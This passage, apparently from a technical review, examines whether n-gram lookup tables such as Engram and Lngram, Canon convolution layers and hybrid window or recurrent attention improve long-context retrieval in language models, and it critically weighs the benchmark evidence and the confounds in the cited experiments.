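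Other fixed-budget tests give small and mixed results. The small gains Zheng and colleagues found at 2 billion parameters persisted at 8 billion, where Lngram raised the average score on a slightly different set of benchmarks by 1.0 point. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary Engram models as baselines for a different kind of table. These models scored 0.5 points higher than models with experts alone at 2.8 billion parameters, but 0.6 points lower at 0.9 billion.

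Both of those results depend on very few benchmarks. At the larger size, the whole gain comes from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. At the smaller size, Engram trailed only because it scored 47.0 on BoolQ, below the 50 expected from random guessing. Without BoolQ, it would have led by about half a point.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built LongCat-Flash-Lite, reached a stronger conclusion, stated in their paper's title, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. The Qwen team describes the best split in that paper as consistent with its own loss minimum, so the two teams differ mainly over how much a model gains from moving parameters from experts to embeddings. Because LongCat's table feeds into the input embeddings, a comparison with an expert-only model can't show which layers, if any, have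 less work to do because of the table.

### Filling the table with ready-made phrases

An Engram table starts with no information about phrases, and training determines what it stores. Cheng, Guan and colleagues instead filled their table before training. They took the million most frequent sequences of each length from two to four tokens, ran each sequence through Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger trained model, and stored the vector at the sequence's last token. The model they were training looked up the longest stored sequence that matched the current text, and used an ordinary Engram table when there was no match.

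Because the larger model read each phrase without any surrounding text, each stored vector is the same in every context. A model that looks up these vectors gets something close to an already assembled representation of each phrase. At 2.8 billion trainable parameters, this approach averaged 53.9 on the benchmarks, compared with 52.4 for Engram and 52.0 for experts alone.

The three models match only in their number of trainable parameters. The frozen vectors add about 12.3 billion numbers, more than four times the size of the model, and they come from a larger network. They provide both phrase assembly and knowledge from that network, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

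The contents of the lookup table matter, and the extra storage and pathway evidently add little by themselves. In the 0.9-billion-parameter models, Cheng, Guan and colleagues compared vectors from three source models, using the same number of entries each time. The gain over experts alone was 1.4 points with vectors from Qwen3.5, 0.8 with those from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.2 with those from GLM-4.7-Flash. Many of the GLM vectors pointed in almost the same direction, so they hardly distinguished one phrase from another.

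Vectors from around layer 6 of Qwen3.5 reduced the loss most, while those from deeper layers could raise it. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suggest that a small model can't interpret the more abstract vectors from a large model's later layers. Layer 6 is also about where Llama 2 7B and Vicuna finished assembling long words and a name, so the most useful thing to store may be a phrase that the source model has just assembled. These are different models and the matching depth may be a coincidence, but it is some of the better evidence that assembled phrases are useful to a network.

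Cheng, Guan and colleagues also report that their model's early layers resemble deeper layers of Qwen3.5, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). This resemblance is not evidence that the lookup table freed attention for other work. The stored vectors come from Qwen3.5, so some resemblance would appear even if the smaller model's layers did exactly the same work as before.

### Tables added to frozen models

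If an experimenter adds a lookup table to a trained model and freezes the model's original weights, no head or layer can learn a new function, so any improvement must come from the information the table supplies.

Zheng and colleagues added an Lngram table of about 200 million parameters to Qwen3-1.7B and trained only the table on driving-related text. The score on one driving exam rose from 50.6 to 55.7, close to the 56.9 from fine-tuning the whole model, but the average on five general benchmarks fell from 72.6 to 67.0. A table can evidently add knowledge without freeing any capacity in the model's layers, and its output can also interfere with tasks that the unchanged layers handled well.

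Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, went further and removed the training as well. Their module has no learned table. It averages the model's own embeddings for the last two and the last three tokens, and adds each average to the residual stream in proportion to how well it fits:

$$g_{t,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} e_{t-k}, \qquad h'_t = h_t + \lambda \sum_{n \in \{2,3\}} \max\big(0, \cos(h_t, g_{t,n})\big)\, g_{t,n}$$

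Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$, $h_t$ is the residual stream at that position, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale. An average ignores order, so "New York" and "York New" give the same vector, which does not encode that the words name a city.

Even so, the average over ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in all six models tested. If these gains are real, repeating information about the last few tokens inside the network can help even without stored phrases. Part of Engram's benefit might also come from this repetition, since its vectors identify the recent tokens too.

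The gains call for some caution. The largest average gain was in Qwen3-1.7B, and more than a third of it came from GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test on which the unmodified model scored 26.8, little better than guessing. Qu and colleagues also made shuffled and random versions of the vectors, but used them only to check similarity with the residual stream. At one layer of Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.31 for the correct tokens, 0.17 for shuffled positions and 0.01 for random tokens. Without benchmark scores for the shuffled version, it is unclear whether the gains depend on the module supplying the right tokens.

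### Does the lookup need more than one token?

Engram hashes token IDs to find its rows, so a table trained with one tokenizer is useless with another. "Genghis" becomes "Gen", "gh" and "is" in one tokenizer and "G", "eng" and "his" in another, and the two sequences select different rows. Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, compute the hash from the text's bytes instead, so the same text selects the same rows however the tokenizer splits it.

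For this to work, they also had to include single tokens as addresses, since a single token in one tokenizer may be a pair in another. To test whether single tokens accounted for the benefit, they froze a table trained with a 7-billion-parameter model and attached it to two smaller models with a different tokenizer. One model could look up runs of up to seven tokens, and the other could look up only single tokens. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

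| What the model looks up | Benchmark average, module on | Benchmark average, module off | Bits per byte, on | Bits per byte, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 54.4 | 54.2 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| Runs of up to seven tokens | 54.6 | 53.3 | 0.845 | 0.872 |

Switching the module off barely affected the single-token model and clearly hurt the seven-token model, so Lim and Chieu conclude that the benefit comes from the longer runs. But with the module on, the two models' benchmark averages are practically equal. The seven-token model drops further mostly because the rest of it is weaker on its own. Its advantage in predicting text, 0.845 against 0.851, is real but small.

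That pattern fits the claim that a table takes over work from the layers, since the layers trained with the useful table do worse without it than the control's layers do. Any capacity this freed did not visibly improve benchmark scores. However, none of the benchmarks needs long context, so a gain limited to long texts would not appear in them.

A separate experiment by Lim and Chieu seems at first to show the opposite. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model from scratch with a standard Engram table of 0.8 billion parameters. With the table switched off, the model still averaged 58.7, compared with 55.6 for the same network trained without a table. This is roughly what one would expect if a table frees layers to learn something better.

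The rest of the results make that reading doubtful. Even with its table on, the Engram model predicted Wikipedia text worse than the smaller model, at 0.919 bits per byte compared with 0.861. An extra 0.8 billion parameters should not make predictions worse, so the training runs may have differed in some other way. Each model was also trained only once. The advantage also did not reappear in the small model with the frozen table. After 100 billion training tokens, that model averaged 52.8 with the module off, while an equivalent model trained without the module averaged 56.0.

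### Long-context comparisons

Among these follow-up studies, only Zheng and colleagues' tests long contexts with and without a table. Lngram reached lower perplexity at up to 64,000 tokens after extension training on only about 260 million tokens, compared with 30 billion for Engram.

Zheng and colleagues also do not describe matching the models on pre-training loss. The Lngram model was already better on short benchmarks, so it may simply have been the better model at every length. Average perplexity also cannot replace a comparison on tasks that require retrieval or following chains of variables.

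The other experiments were not designed for this question. Cheng, Guan and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and Lim and Chieu on sequences of at most 4,096. Qu and colleagues used benchmarks that cover mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning, but not retrieval from long texts. So none of these studies repeats the equal-loss comparison that is the main evidence that Engram helps with long contexts.

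### Released models

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LongCat-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all use n-gram tables, so the design works at full scale. The table's contribution to their long-context performance is much harder to establish. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, has 125 billion parameters, with 6 billion active for each token, and another 51 billion in its table. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports its RULER scores at lengths of up to a million tokens, but these compare two kinds of attention in a model that has its table in both cases, so they don't isolate the table's effect.

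Three quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent design instead of full attention. Late in pre-training, the team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention and trained the model on about 200 billion tokens in sequences of 256,000. Either the sparse attention or the training on long sequences could change long-context scores, even without a lookup table.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a different residual stream, with four parallel branches and a learned gate in each layer that controls how much the layer reads from each branch. In the Qwen team's tests on a 20-layer model, the output of the first token-mixing layer made up 2 percent of the input to a late attention layer with an ordinary residual stream, and almost 14 percent with the four gated branches. Late attention heads therefore receive much more of what the first layer computed, which probably includes information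 about neighbouring tokens. A lookup table could improve the keys of those heads in a similar way, so one could not tell from a better retrieval score whether the table or the gated branches were responsible.

Even the improvement in loss came from more than one change. Early in the production run, the gated residual stream lowered the loss by 0.026. The full design lowered it by another 0.032, but that step added both the table and a refined version of the residual stream.

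The newest of these models is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for local deployment, coding and long inputs. *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) points out that the "35B" in the name excludes the lookup table, which holds another 20.5 billion parameters and can be kept in main memory or on a solid-state drive. Qwen's model page lists a total of 57 billion, which also includes a module of about 2 billion parameters that drafts several tokens at once.

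The lookup closely follows Engram's, with sixteen rows for each position. The rows are longer than Engram's, at 128 numbers each, and together form a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the model uses at layer 2. At 16 bits per number, the model reads only about 4 kilobytes per token from a table of roughly 160 million rows.

The table accounts for about 39 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, not counting the drafting module. That is well above the 20 to 25 percent that gave Engram its lowest loss at a fixed budget. The larger share makes sense if Qwen uses the table as extra storage that needs little compute, rather than as a replacement for experts, as in the enlargement test. Kellogg sees the design as a way to separate obscure knowledge from a small reasoning core. The ablations support the knowledge part of this view better than the reasoning part.

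Qwen4 can handle 1,048,576 tokens of context, but its table covers three tokens at a time. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a directory entry based on the model card, lists a combination of linear and sparse attention, which directly reduces the computation needed for long inputs. Crediting the table with any of the model's long-context ability would require a comparison with a model that has the same attention, residual stream and training data but no table.

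Because the weights are open, an experimenter could run an easier test by switching off the table and measuring retrieval at 4,000, 64,000 and a million tokens. The drop in retrieval would show only how much the trained model depends on its table. But if the drop were no larger for long texts than for short ones, it would be hard to argue that the table particularly helps with long context.

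## Giving local work to short convolutions, small windows and recurrent layers

An n-gram table is one of several components that can do local work in place of full attention, which can reach every earlier token. A short convolution mixes each position's vector with those of the few positions before it. Sliding-window attention limits heads to a fixed number of recent tokens. A recurrent layer compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory. If an n-gram table improves long-context performance by freeing full attention from local work, these components should improve it too. Short convolutions are the cleanest test of this because they have almost no parameters in which to store facts or phrases.

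### Mixing each token with the three before it

Model designers have used this kind of mixing for years. RWKV, a family of recurrent models, blends each token's vector with the one before it. The Primer transformer applies short convolutions to its queries, keys and values, much as Olsson and colleagues did with their smeared keys. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, generalised the idea and named the result Canon layers, after the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. A Canon layer computes

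$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j},$$

where $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$, the $w_j$ are learned vectors of weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each transformer layer has room for four of them: before the attention heads, on the queries, keys and values, before the feed-forward block, and inside it. Together they add less than half a percent to the parameters of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

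A Canon layer brings "New" and "York" to the position of "City", and the rest of the network interprets the three tokens. Unlike a table, the layer stores nothing about New York City. Even fixed random weights gave large gains in Allen-Zhu's tests, so the exact mix seems to matter less than having the neighbours' vectors available. But using a single weight for each distance, instead of a vector of weights, could make a model worse, perhaps because the neighbours were then harder for later layers to distinguish.

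A small experiment confirms that such mixing can supply the missing step of an induction search. A one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers to copy sequences of 500 tokens. A two-layer transformer copied them perfectly with vectors of 16 numbers, and so did a one-layer transformer with Canon layers.

### Longer chains, but not because of the first layer

Allen-Zhu then trained small transformers on five synthetic tasks. The task closest to long-context reasoning gives the model a list of links between nodes and asks which node lies $k$ links after a given one. The model has to answer without writing down the nodes in between, so the task resembles RULER's variable tracking in a context of 2,048 tokens.

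When training included chains of up to eight links, an ordinary transformer with rotary encoding scored near zero at four links, while the same model with Canon layers scored above 50 percent at eight. In a harder version, each node's name was five to seven tokens long and chains had up to 16 links. The ordinary transformer failed completely, while the Canon version reached high accuracy at 16 links. Gains on other tasks were smaller. With Canon layers, models handled arithmetic expressions and dependency networks about 30 percent larger and stored 10 to 15 percent more facts per parameter.

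Freeing attention from local copying can't fully explain the longer chains. A Canon layer saves at most the one attention layer that would otherwise copy from neighbouring tokens, and one extra layer can't make chains two to four times as long. Using Canon layers only in the first block also recovered just a small part of the gain. In some cases, the models learned one-link queries equally fast with and without Canon layers, although performance on longer chains improved greatly.

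Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to how the models learn, which is to follow one link, then two, then three. To add a link, the lower layers have to keep details at earlier tokens that were useless for shorter chains, so the training signal has to reach those layers at those positions. Attention can carry the signal there only after it has learned which positions to attend to. Canon layers give the signal a direct path to neighbouring positions at every depth. If he is right, they speed up learning, and an ordinary transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training. The experiment with Canon layers in the first block supports the part of his explanation about later layers, but it doesn't test whether the gain comes from this direct path. An experiment could test that by keeping the convolutions and blocking the gradient that flows through them to earlier positions.

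These results are some evidence against the idea that Engram helps mainly by gathering neighbouring tokens early. Engram has modules at only two of 30 layers, so it is closer to the version with Canon layers in the first block than to the full design.

The better evidence that convolutions take over work from attention comes from models without position encoding. Rotary encoding helps a head find nearby tokens, and without position encoding the transformers scored close to zero on all five tasks. With Canon layers, they did about as well as rotary models that also had Canon layers. They were slightly better on the chains and fell behind mainly in parsing long sequences generated by a formal grammar. So the heads evidently no longer had to find the neighbouring tokens themselves. Putting Canon layers only in the first block helped these models the least, which suggests that models need to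 find nearby tokens at every depth, and that a table near the input could take over only part of that work.

### Canon layers at larger scale

When Allen-Zhu first trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, Canon layers gave ordinary rotary transformers no clear gain. The random seed alone could change benchmark scores by up to 4 points. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison with larger models and at least ten times as much training text. The BabiLong benchmark hides the facts of short puzzles in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Each entry gives the score without Canon layers, then with them.

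| Parameters and training tokens | Average of 13 general benchmarks | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 36.0 → 45.3 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 34.1 → 43.7 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 42.4 → 49.4 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 51.3 → 55.3 |

The 8-billion-parameter model with Canon layers also reached the baseline's final MMLU score with about 28 percent fewer training tokens. These gains are substantial for a component that adds 0.07 percent to the parameters. The larger gain on BabiLong fits the hypothesis, but it shrank from 9.3 points to 4.0 as the models grew. The BabiLong average also includes puzzles without any filler, so some of the gain may be unrelated to distance. Unlike Cheng and colleagues in their work on Engram, Allen-Zhu did not compare models with equal loss.

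A simpler test gave the most striking result. Five sentences, each stating a different person's birth year, are spread through unrelated Wikipedia text, and the model has to give the first person's birth year. With 4,000 tokens of background text, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8 to 93.1 percent.

But with 500 tokens of background, transformers of every size scored at least 99.5 percent with or without Canon layers. At 2,000 tokens, both 8-billion-parameter models still scored above 97 percent. At 4,000, the whole prompt could exceed the 4,096-token training length. At 5,000, the ordinary transformers scored at most 2.6 percent, while the Canon versions scored 27 to 70 percent. Much of the gap therefore appears when the text exceeds the training length. The Canon versions also apply rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, which by itself can help with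 longer texts. Allen-Zhu did not test the two changes separately at this scale, so the change in position encoding may have contributed as much as the convolutions to the jump to 93.1 percent.

The longer chains did not reappear either. Most models guessed among the three possible years when they had to combine two statements ("Bob was born in the same year as Ann"). Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background removed most of that advantage.

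Allen-Zhu also added Canon layers to three recurrent designs that already had a short convolution. On the general benchmarks, gated linear attention, the simplest of the three, gained the most. Gated DeltaNet gained about half as much, and Mamba-2 gained little. Extra local mixing evidently helps less when a model already has plenty of it, which fits the report that n-gram tables in Metis-1.6 became inactive behind early convolutions.

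### Seven architectures, nearly the same loss

The Canon experiments mostly compare finished models. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* instead follows long-context ability through training, in seven architectures. One has full attention in every layer. The other six are hybrids that alternate full-attention layers with cheaper ones. Three hybrids use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three use recurrent layers, whose memory is a matrix $S_t$. In the simpler two it follows

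$$S_t = \gamma_t\, S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

At each token, the recurrent layer multiplies its memory by a decay factor $\gamma_t$ and adds the token's key and value. Lightning Attention keeps the factor fixed, and Mamba-2 computes it from the token. Gated DeltaNet also erases the value stored under a key before writing a new one.

The researchers trained each architecture at four sizes, from 71 to 217 million parameters, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens. They used between 100 and 1,000 training tokens per non-embedding parameter. At equal size and training, all seven architectures had almost the same ordinary loss, but their LongPPL differed. With little training, the hybrid with a 2,048-token window had much worse LongPPL than the others. With more training the gap closed, and all the hybrids approached the level of full attention.

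The researchers compared the designs at 665 million parameters by extrapolating from a power law fitted to the smaller models. At that size, they trained only the full-attention model and the hybrid with a 128-token window, and the curves predicted both well. Convergence at that size is a forecast for the other five designs.

### Retrieval happens in the middle, in full attention

A recurrent layer could in principle carry information across the whole text. To test whether it did, the researchers took the fully trained 217-million-parameter models and limited one component at a time to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens. Limiting full attention raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the layers that need less compute changed it little.

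The second half of that result is true by construction for the three window hybrids, whose windows never exceeded 2,048 tokens, but it is informative for the recurrent hybrids. The researchers cut the text into overlapping stretches and cleared the recurrent memory at the start of each, so that it never held more than about 3,000 tokens, and the models performed almost as well. The study gave these layers small memories to keep parameter counts equal, but Allen-Zhu found the same weakness in models with larger memories and no full attention. The best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68 percent on the birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of background.

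The researchers also trained a probe at each layer to identify which of eight numbers a 16,000-token text contained, using only the vector at the last token of the question. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the middle layers of the 18-layer models, with layers counted from zero. In the hybrids, odd-numbered layers have full attention.

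| Layer | Full attention throughout | 128-token window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 28.2 |
| 7 | 14.5 | 39.2 | 32.7 |
| 8 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 27.1 |
| 9 | 47.7 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 95.3 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| 11 | 92.8 | 75.8 | 60.0 |
| 12 | 92.3 | 69.1 | 58.1 |
| 13 | 89.6 | 85.0 | 77.5 |

In the hybrid models, the answer arrives almost entirely in the full-attention layers, and the layers between them tend to make it less distinct. In the model that uses full attention in every layer, the answer arrives almost entirely in layers 9 and 10. Oskin found the matching heads of Mistral-7B at a similar relative depth.

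This matters for the argument about tables because a table at layer 2 would take work from layers that do no visible retrieval. This could still help if those layers then prepared better keys, or if training moved retrieval earlier. The probe cannot detect better keys because it reads only the end of the question, not the number's position. But it could detect earlier retrieval, and running it on Cheng and colleagues' matched models would be an easy way to check for that.

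### Large-Window Laziness

A wider window slows down long-range learning, the study argues, because a 2,048-token window already covers most of the text that helps predict the next token. The window layers can then reduce the loss by themselves, and searching further back with full attention lowers it only a little more. With a 128-token window, much more of the useful text falls outside the window, so the full-attention layers have to learn to search early. The study calls this effect "Large-Window Laziness".

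One piece of evidence is an estimate of how much distant tokens matter. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to measure

$$G(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{T-d}} \right\rVert\right],$$

where $e_{T-d}$ is the embedding of the token $d$ positions before the end of the text and $s$ is a sum of the model's scores for the last 20 tokens. A large value means that a small change to that token would noticeably change the scores. The measure was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens and then flattened out. It is only a proxy, since it comes from a finished model with a different architecture, and averaging over all predictions can hide the few that depend heavily on distant text.

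Tracking the retrieval heads during training gives more direct evidence. For each hybrid, the researchers picked the two full-attention heads that put the most attention on a needle at the end of training, then traced them back through earlier checkpoints. In the hybrid with the 2,048-token window, these heads spread their attention widely for longer, and their query and key weights took longer to approach their final values. In separate 4,000-step runs, that hybrid's main retrieval head received little training signal until about step 1,500. The signal arrived much earlier with smaller windows, and the other heads in the 2,048-token model showed no such delay.

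These runs differed only in window size, so they are good evidence that wide windows delay retrieval heads. The reason for the delay is less certain. A further test would be to train on texts in which the useful earlier passages always lie more than 2,048 tokens back, beyond the wide window's reach. If the delay occurs because the window substitutes for searching, it should then disappear.

### Less position information in full attention

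If full attention handles retrieval and other layers handle nearby tokens, full attention may not need to encode position. The researchers removed rotary encoding from the full-attention layers of the hybrid with the 128-token window and kept it in the window layers. They then tested models with 665 million parameters on RULER at 16,000 tokens.

| RULER at 16k | Full attention throughout | Hybrid | Hybrid, no position encoding in full attention |
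|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 13 tests | 47.2 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| Average of the 8 needle tests | 67.1 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
| Multi-value | 36.3 | 44.1 | 85.5 |
| Multi-query | 36.9 | 42.1 | 82.5 |
| Variable tracking | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Common-word extraction | 0.5 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Frequent-word extraction | 40.2 | 35.0 | 0.5 |

The average rose by nearly 7 points while scores on short texts stayed about the same, but the whole gain came from needle tests. Frequent-word extraction fell sharply, and variable tracking, already very poor, got slightly worse. Engram, by contrast, improved both of these as well as multi-query retrieval, so it probably doesn't work simply by making attention rely more on content and less on position.

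The first two columns test the hypothesis more directly, since half the hybrid's layers do only local work and cannot reach distant text. The hybrid raised the average from 25.1 to 35.3 at 217 million parameters, but made no real difference to it at 665 million. On one test with several keys, the smaller hybrid scored 75.5 against the baseline's 30.0, while the larger one scored 83.5 against the baseline's 95.5. Dedicated local layers can evidently help a small model to retrieve, but the benefit had disappeared at 665 million parameters.

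Other ways of dividing the work mattered less. Using full attention in one layer in four instead of one in two made long-context performance worse in the smallest models, but the gap closed as models grew. Mixing windowed and full-attention heads within each layer gave about the same final result as alternating layers, although long-range ability developed more slowly. If local heads held back the other heads in their layer, separating them might have given a clearer advantage.

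The largest model in the study is small by current standards and trained on only about 100 billion tokens. All the models also trained on 16,000-token texts from the start, whereas the Engram models first trained on 4,096-token segments. Qwen's experience with larger models suggests caution about removing position encoding from full attention. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that removing it made little difference during pre-training, but after post-training the models without it much more often failed to stop generating, and Qwen kept rotary encoding.

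### What Qwen's later attention layers read

The Qwen team also compared three 28-layer MoE models, each with 25 billion parameters and about 3 billion active per token. The first used full attention in every layer. In three of every four layers, the second used a 128-token window and the third used Gated DeltaNet. All three trained on 400 billion tokens in short sequences and another 80 billion in sequences of 32,000 tokens.

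| Test | Full attention | 128-token window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| BBH | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| MATH | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.1 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| Average of nine benchmarks | 49.9 | 51.2 | 53.8 |

Models of this size can therefore do without full attention in most layers, and they score slightly better on short benchmarks. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the comparison includes no long-context test. Gated DeltaNet's advantage may come partly from its built-in convolutions. Allen-Zhu found that gated linear attention, a simpler design, nearly matched Gated DeltaNet once both had Canon layers.

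In the team's analysis of the residual stream, the first layer's Gated DeltaNet output made up a 0.020 share of what the attention heads at layer 15 read. The four gated branches raised that share to 0.138. An equal split among all earlier blocks would be about 0.03. The share stayed between 0.072 and 0.138 for every layer from 10 to 19, so it did not fade with depth.

One of the four branches carried most of this information. The model wrote to it heavily at layer 0 and barely changed it afterwards, while the other branches mostly passed information between nearby layers. The full-attention layers read from it most. The first feed-forward block's share at layer 15 also rose, from 0.008 to 0.058. The models with and without the extra branches had the same mix of attention and recurrent layers, so the wider residual stream caused the change.

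The first layer's output should contain a good deal of local information because the layer uses short convolutions. When the design made that output easy to preserve, training preserved it, and the full attention layers received it as input. This fits the idea that local information makes better queries and keys for a distant search. If the first layer served only to relieve later layers of local work, there would be less reason to carry its output through 15 layers. But a large share of first-layer output in the late attention layers' input doesn't prove that the heads depend on it. Testing that would require removing the first layer's contribution from the input of those layers alone and measuring whether retrieval suffers.

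### Three tokens of help or two thousand

Wide windows and n-gram tables both do work that full attention would otherwise do, but wide windows slowed the development of retrieval, while Engram, which uses n-gram tables, came with better retrieval scores. The difference may be due to how far back each one reaches. Suppose "Detective Okafor" appears in a trial transcript and "Detective" comes up again 800 tokens later. Finding the earlier mention helps predict "Okafor" and lowers the loss, which trains a full-attention head to search. The same head can then find a mention 8,000 tokens back. A 2,048-token window also covers the earlier mention, so full attention loses much of this training. A four-token convolution doesn't reach that far, so full attention still has to learn to search.

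A table is a less clear case because its stored entries can predict some words. If it supplies "City" after "New York", the model gains little from finding "New York City" earlier in the text. A large table could therefore give the model less practice at searching earlier text, though only for phrases that are common enough in the training text.

In the hybrid study, the researchers removed the short convolutions from Gated DeltaNet for the main comparison, but they also trained the smallest model with them. This gives one direct measurement of how much very short-range processing helps. The table gives LongPPL, where lower is better.

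| Training tokens per parameter | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With short convolutions | 80.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| Without | 91.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 11.0 |

At 200 tokens per parameter, the convolutions lowered LongPPL by 23 percent. At 1,000, LongPPL was 3 percent higher with the convolutions than without them, although ordinary loss was still slightly better. These results come from one small model and the late difference could be noise, but the early advantage had clearly gone. The convolutions seem to have sped up long-range learning without improving the final result.

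Cheng and colleagues trained their Engram model on about 69 tokens per active parameter, less than the smallest budget in this table. These ratios aren't strictly comparable between an MoE model and a small dense one, but Engram's advantage in LongPPL could also disappear with longer training.

One set of training runs could test both ideas by comparing hybrids with windows of 4, 16, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens against full-attention models that have a short convolution, an n-gram table or neither. The experimenter would record when retrieval heads form and measure LongPPL and RULER as training continues up to 1,000 tokens per parameter. If a table frees capacity that the model then uses for long-range work, the table's advantage should last. If it mainly speeds up learning, the advantage should peak early and fade. If it removes practice in searching, the model should be slower to learn to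 copy phrases that the table covers than names that appear only in the current context.

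## Rival explanations of the long-context gains, compared

Engram's long-context gains are uneven. At equal pre-training loss, the model with Engram made almost no errors in frequent-word extraction and few in multi-query retrieval, but it barely beat the baseline in multi-key retrieval. An explanation of the gains should account for this unevenness. More than one explanation may be true, since adding Engram changes a model in several ways.

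### Further training improves the same tests

Engram may improve the model overall, and better models usually do better on long texts. Cheng and colleagues matched the models on average loss to rule this out, but a model can be better in ways that average loss doesn't capture. Their saved versions of the Engram model offer another check, because they differ only in the length of pre-training. The table below, calculated from their scores, compares the gain from adding Engram with the gain from pre-training the Engram model for 9,000 more steps.

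| RULER test at 32k | Gain from Engram at equal loss | Share of the baseline's errors removed | Gain from 9,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query | +12.8 | 81% | +7.5 |
| Variable tracking | +10.2 | 44% | +5.8 |
| Multi-value | +2.8 | 38% | +3.5 |
| Multi-key | +1.0 | 8% | +1.0 |
| Frequent-word extraction | +25.6 | 95% | −0.3 |

The first four tests rank in the same order in both columns of gains. Ordinary pre-training also improves multi-query retrieval the most and barely changes the multi-key score. The lack of a multi-key gain is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because these models may improve slowly on that test whatever the cause.

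The comparison is rough. With about 100 prompts per subtask, gains of 6 or 7 points could be partly noise. The extra steps also trained the table, so a model without a table might improve differently. Long-context scores for earlier versions of the baseline would settle this, but Cheng and colleagues report them only for the final version.

Frequent-word extraction doesn't fit the pattern, because even the least trained Engram model scored near the maximum. That model also beat the baseline on several other tests despite its higher loss. If Engram makes a better model, the improvement must be in something that average loss largely doesn't measure.

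A general improvement explains the Lngram results more easily than a gain specific to long contexts. Zheng and colleagues resampled the test questions and found statistically significant gains on four of five short-context benchmarks. The model's perplexity advantage on books was also larger at short and medium lengths than at long ones.

### Freeing attention directly

If a lookup table frees attention for distant text, the model should attend more to that text, and its advantage should grow with distance. It should also do better on tests with many similar distractors, since the spare heads could help tell them apart. Engram's multi-key result and Lngram's perplexity curve both count against this explanation, though neither is decisive. Two other changes to attention show more directly what relieving it can achieve.

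The first explanation is Qwen Sparse Attention, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. For each token, a small scoring network rates the earlier text in blocks of four tokens. The attention heads attend only to the 512 highest-rated blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus up to three tokens from the latest incomplete block. If every irrelevant token has an attention score of zero, a relevant token needs a score of about 13.9 to get half the attention weight among a million tokens, but only 7.6 among 2,048.

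The Qwen team tested this on RULER and MRCR. In the version of MRCR used here, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one.

| Test and length | Full attention | Qwen Sparse Attention |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128K to 256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K to 512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512K to 1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
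| MRCR, 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Both versions contain the same kind of n-gram table, so the table cannot explain the difference. Removing irrelevant tokens from the competition for attention helps when there are enough of them, but the sparse version's gains appear only beyond 256,000 tokens, the length of its training sequences. At 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, the MRCR scores fell by about a point. Engram's gains appeared at 32,768 tokens, a length its models had trained on, so those gains probably have a different cause.

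The comparison also shows that models with nearly equal loss can differ in long-context performance. During training, the two versions' losses differed by only about 0.0001, far less than the possible gap in the Engram comparison, but their MRCR scores at 512,000 tokens differed by 10 points.

The second change is a gate on the output of each attention head. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute

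$$o'_t = o_t \odot \sigma(x_t W_g),$$

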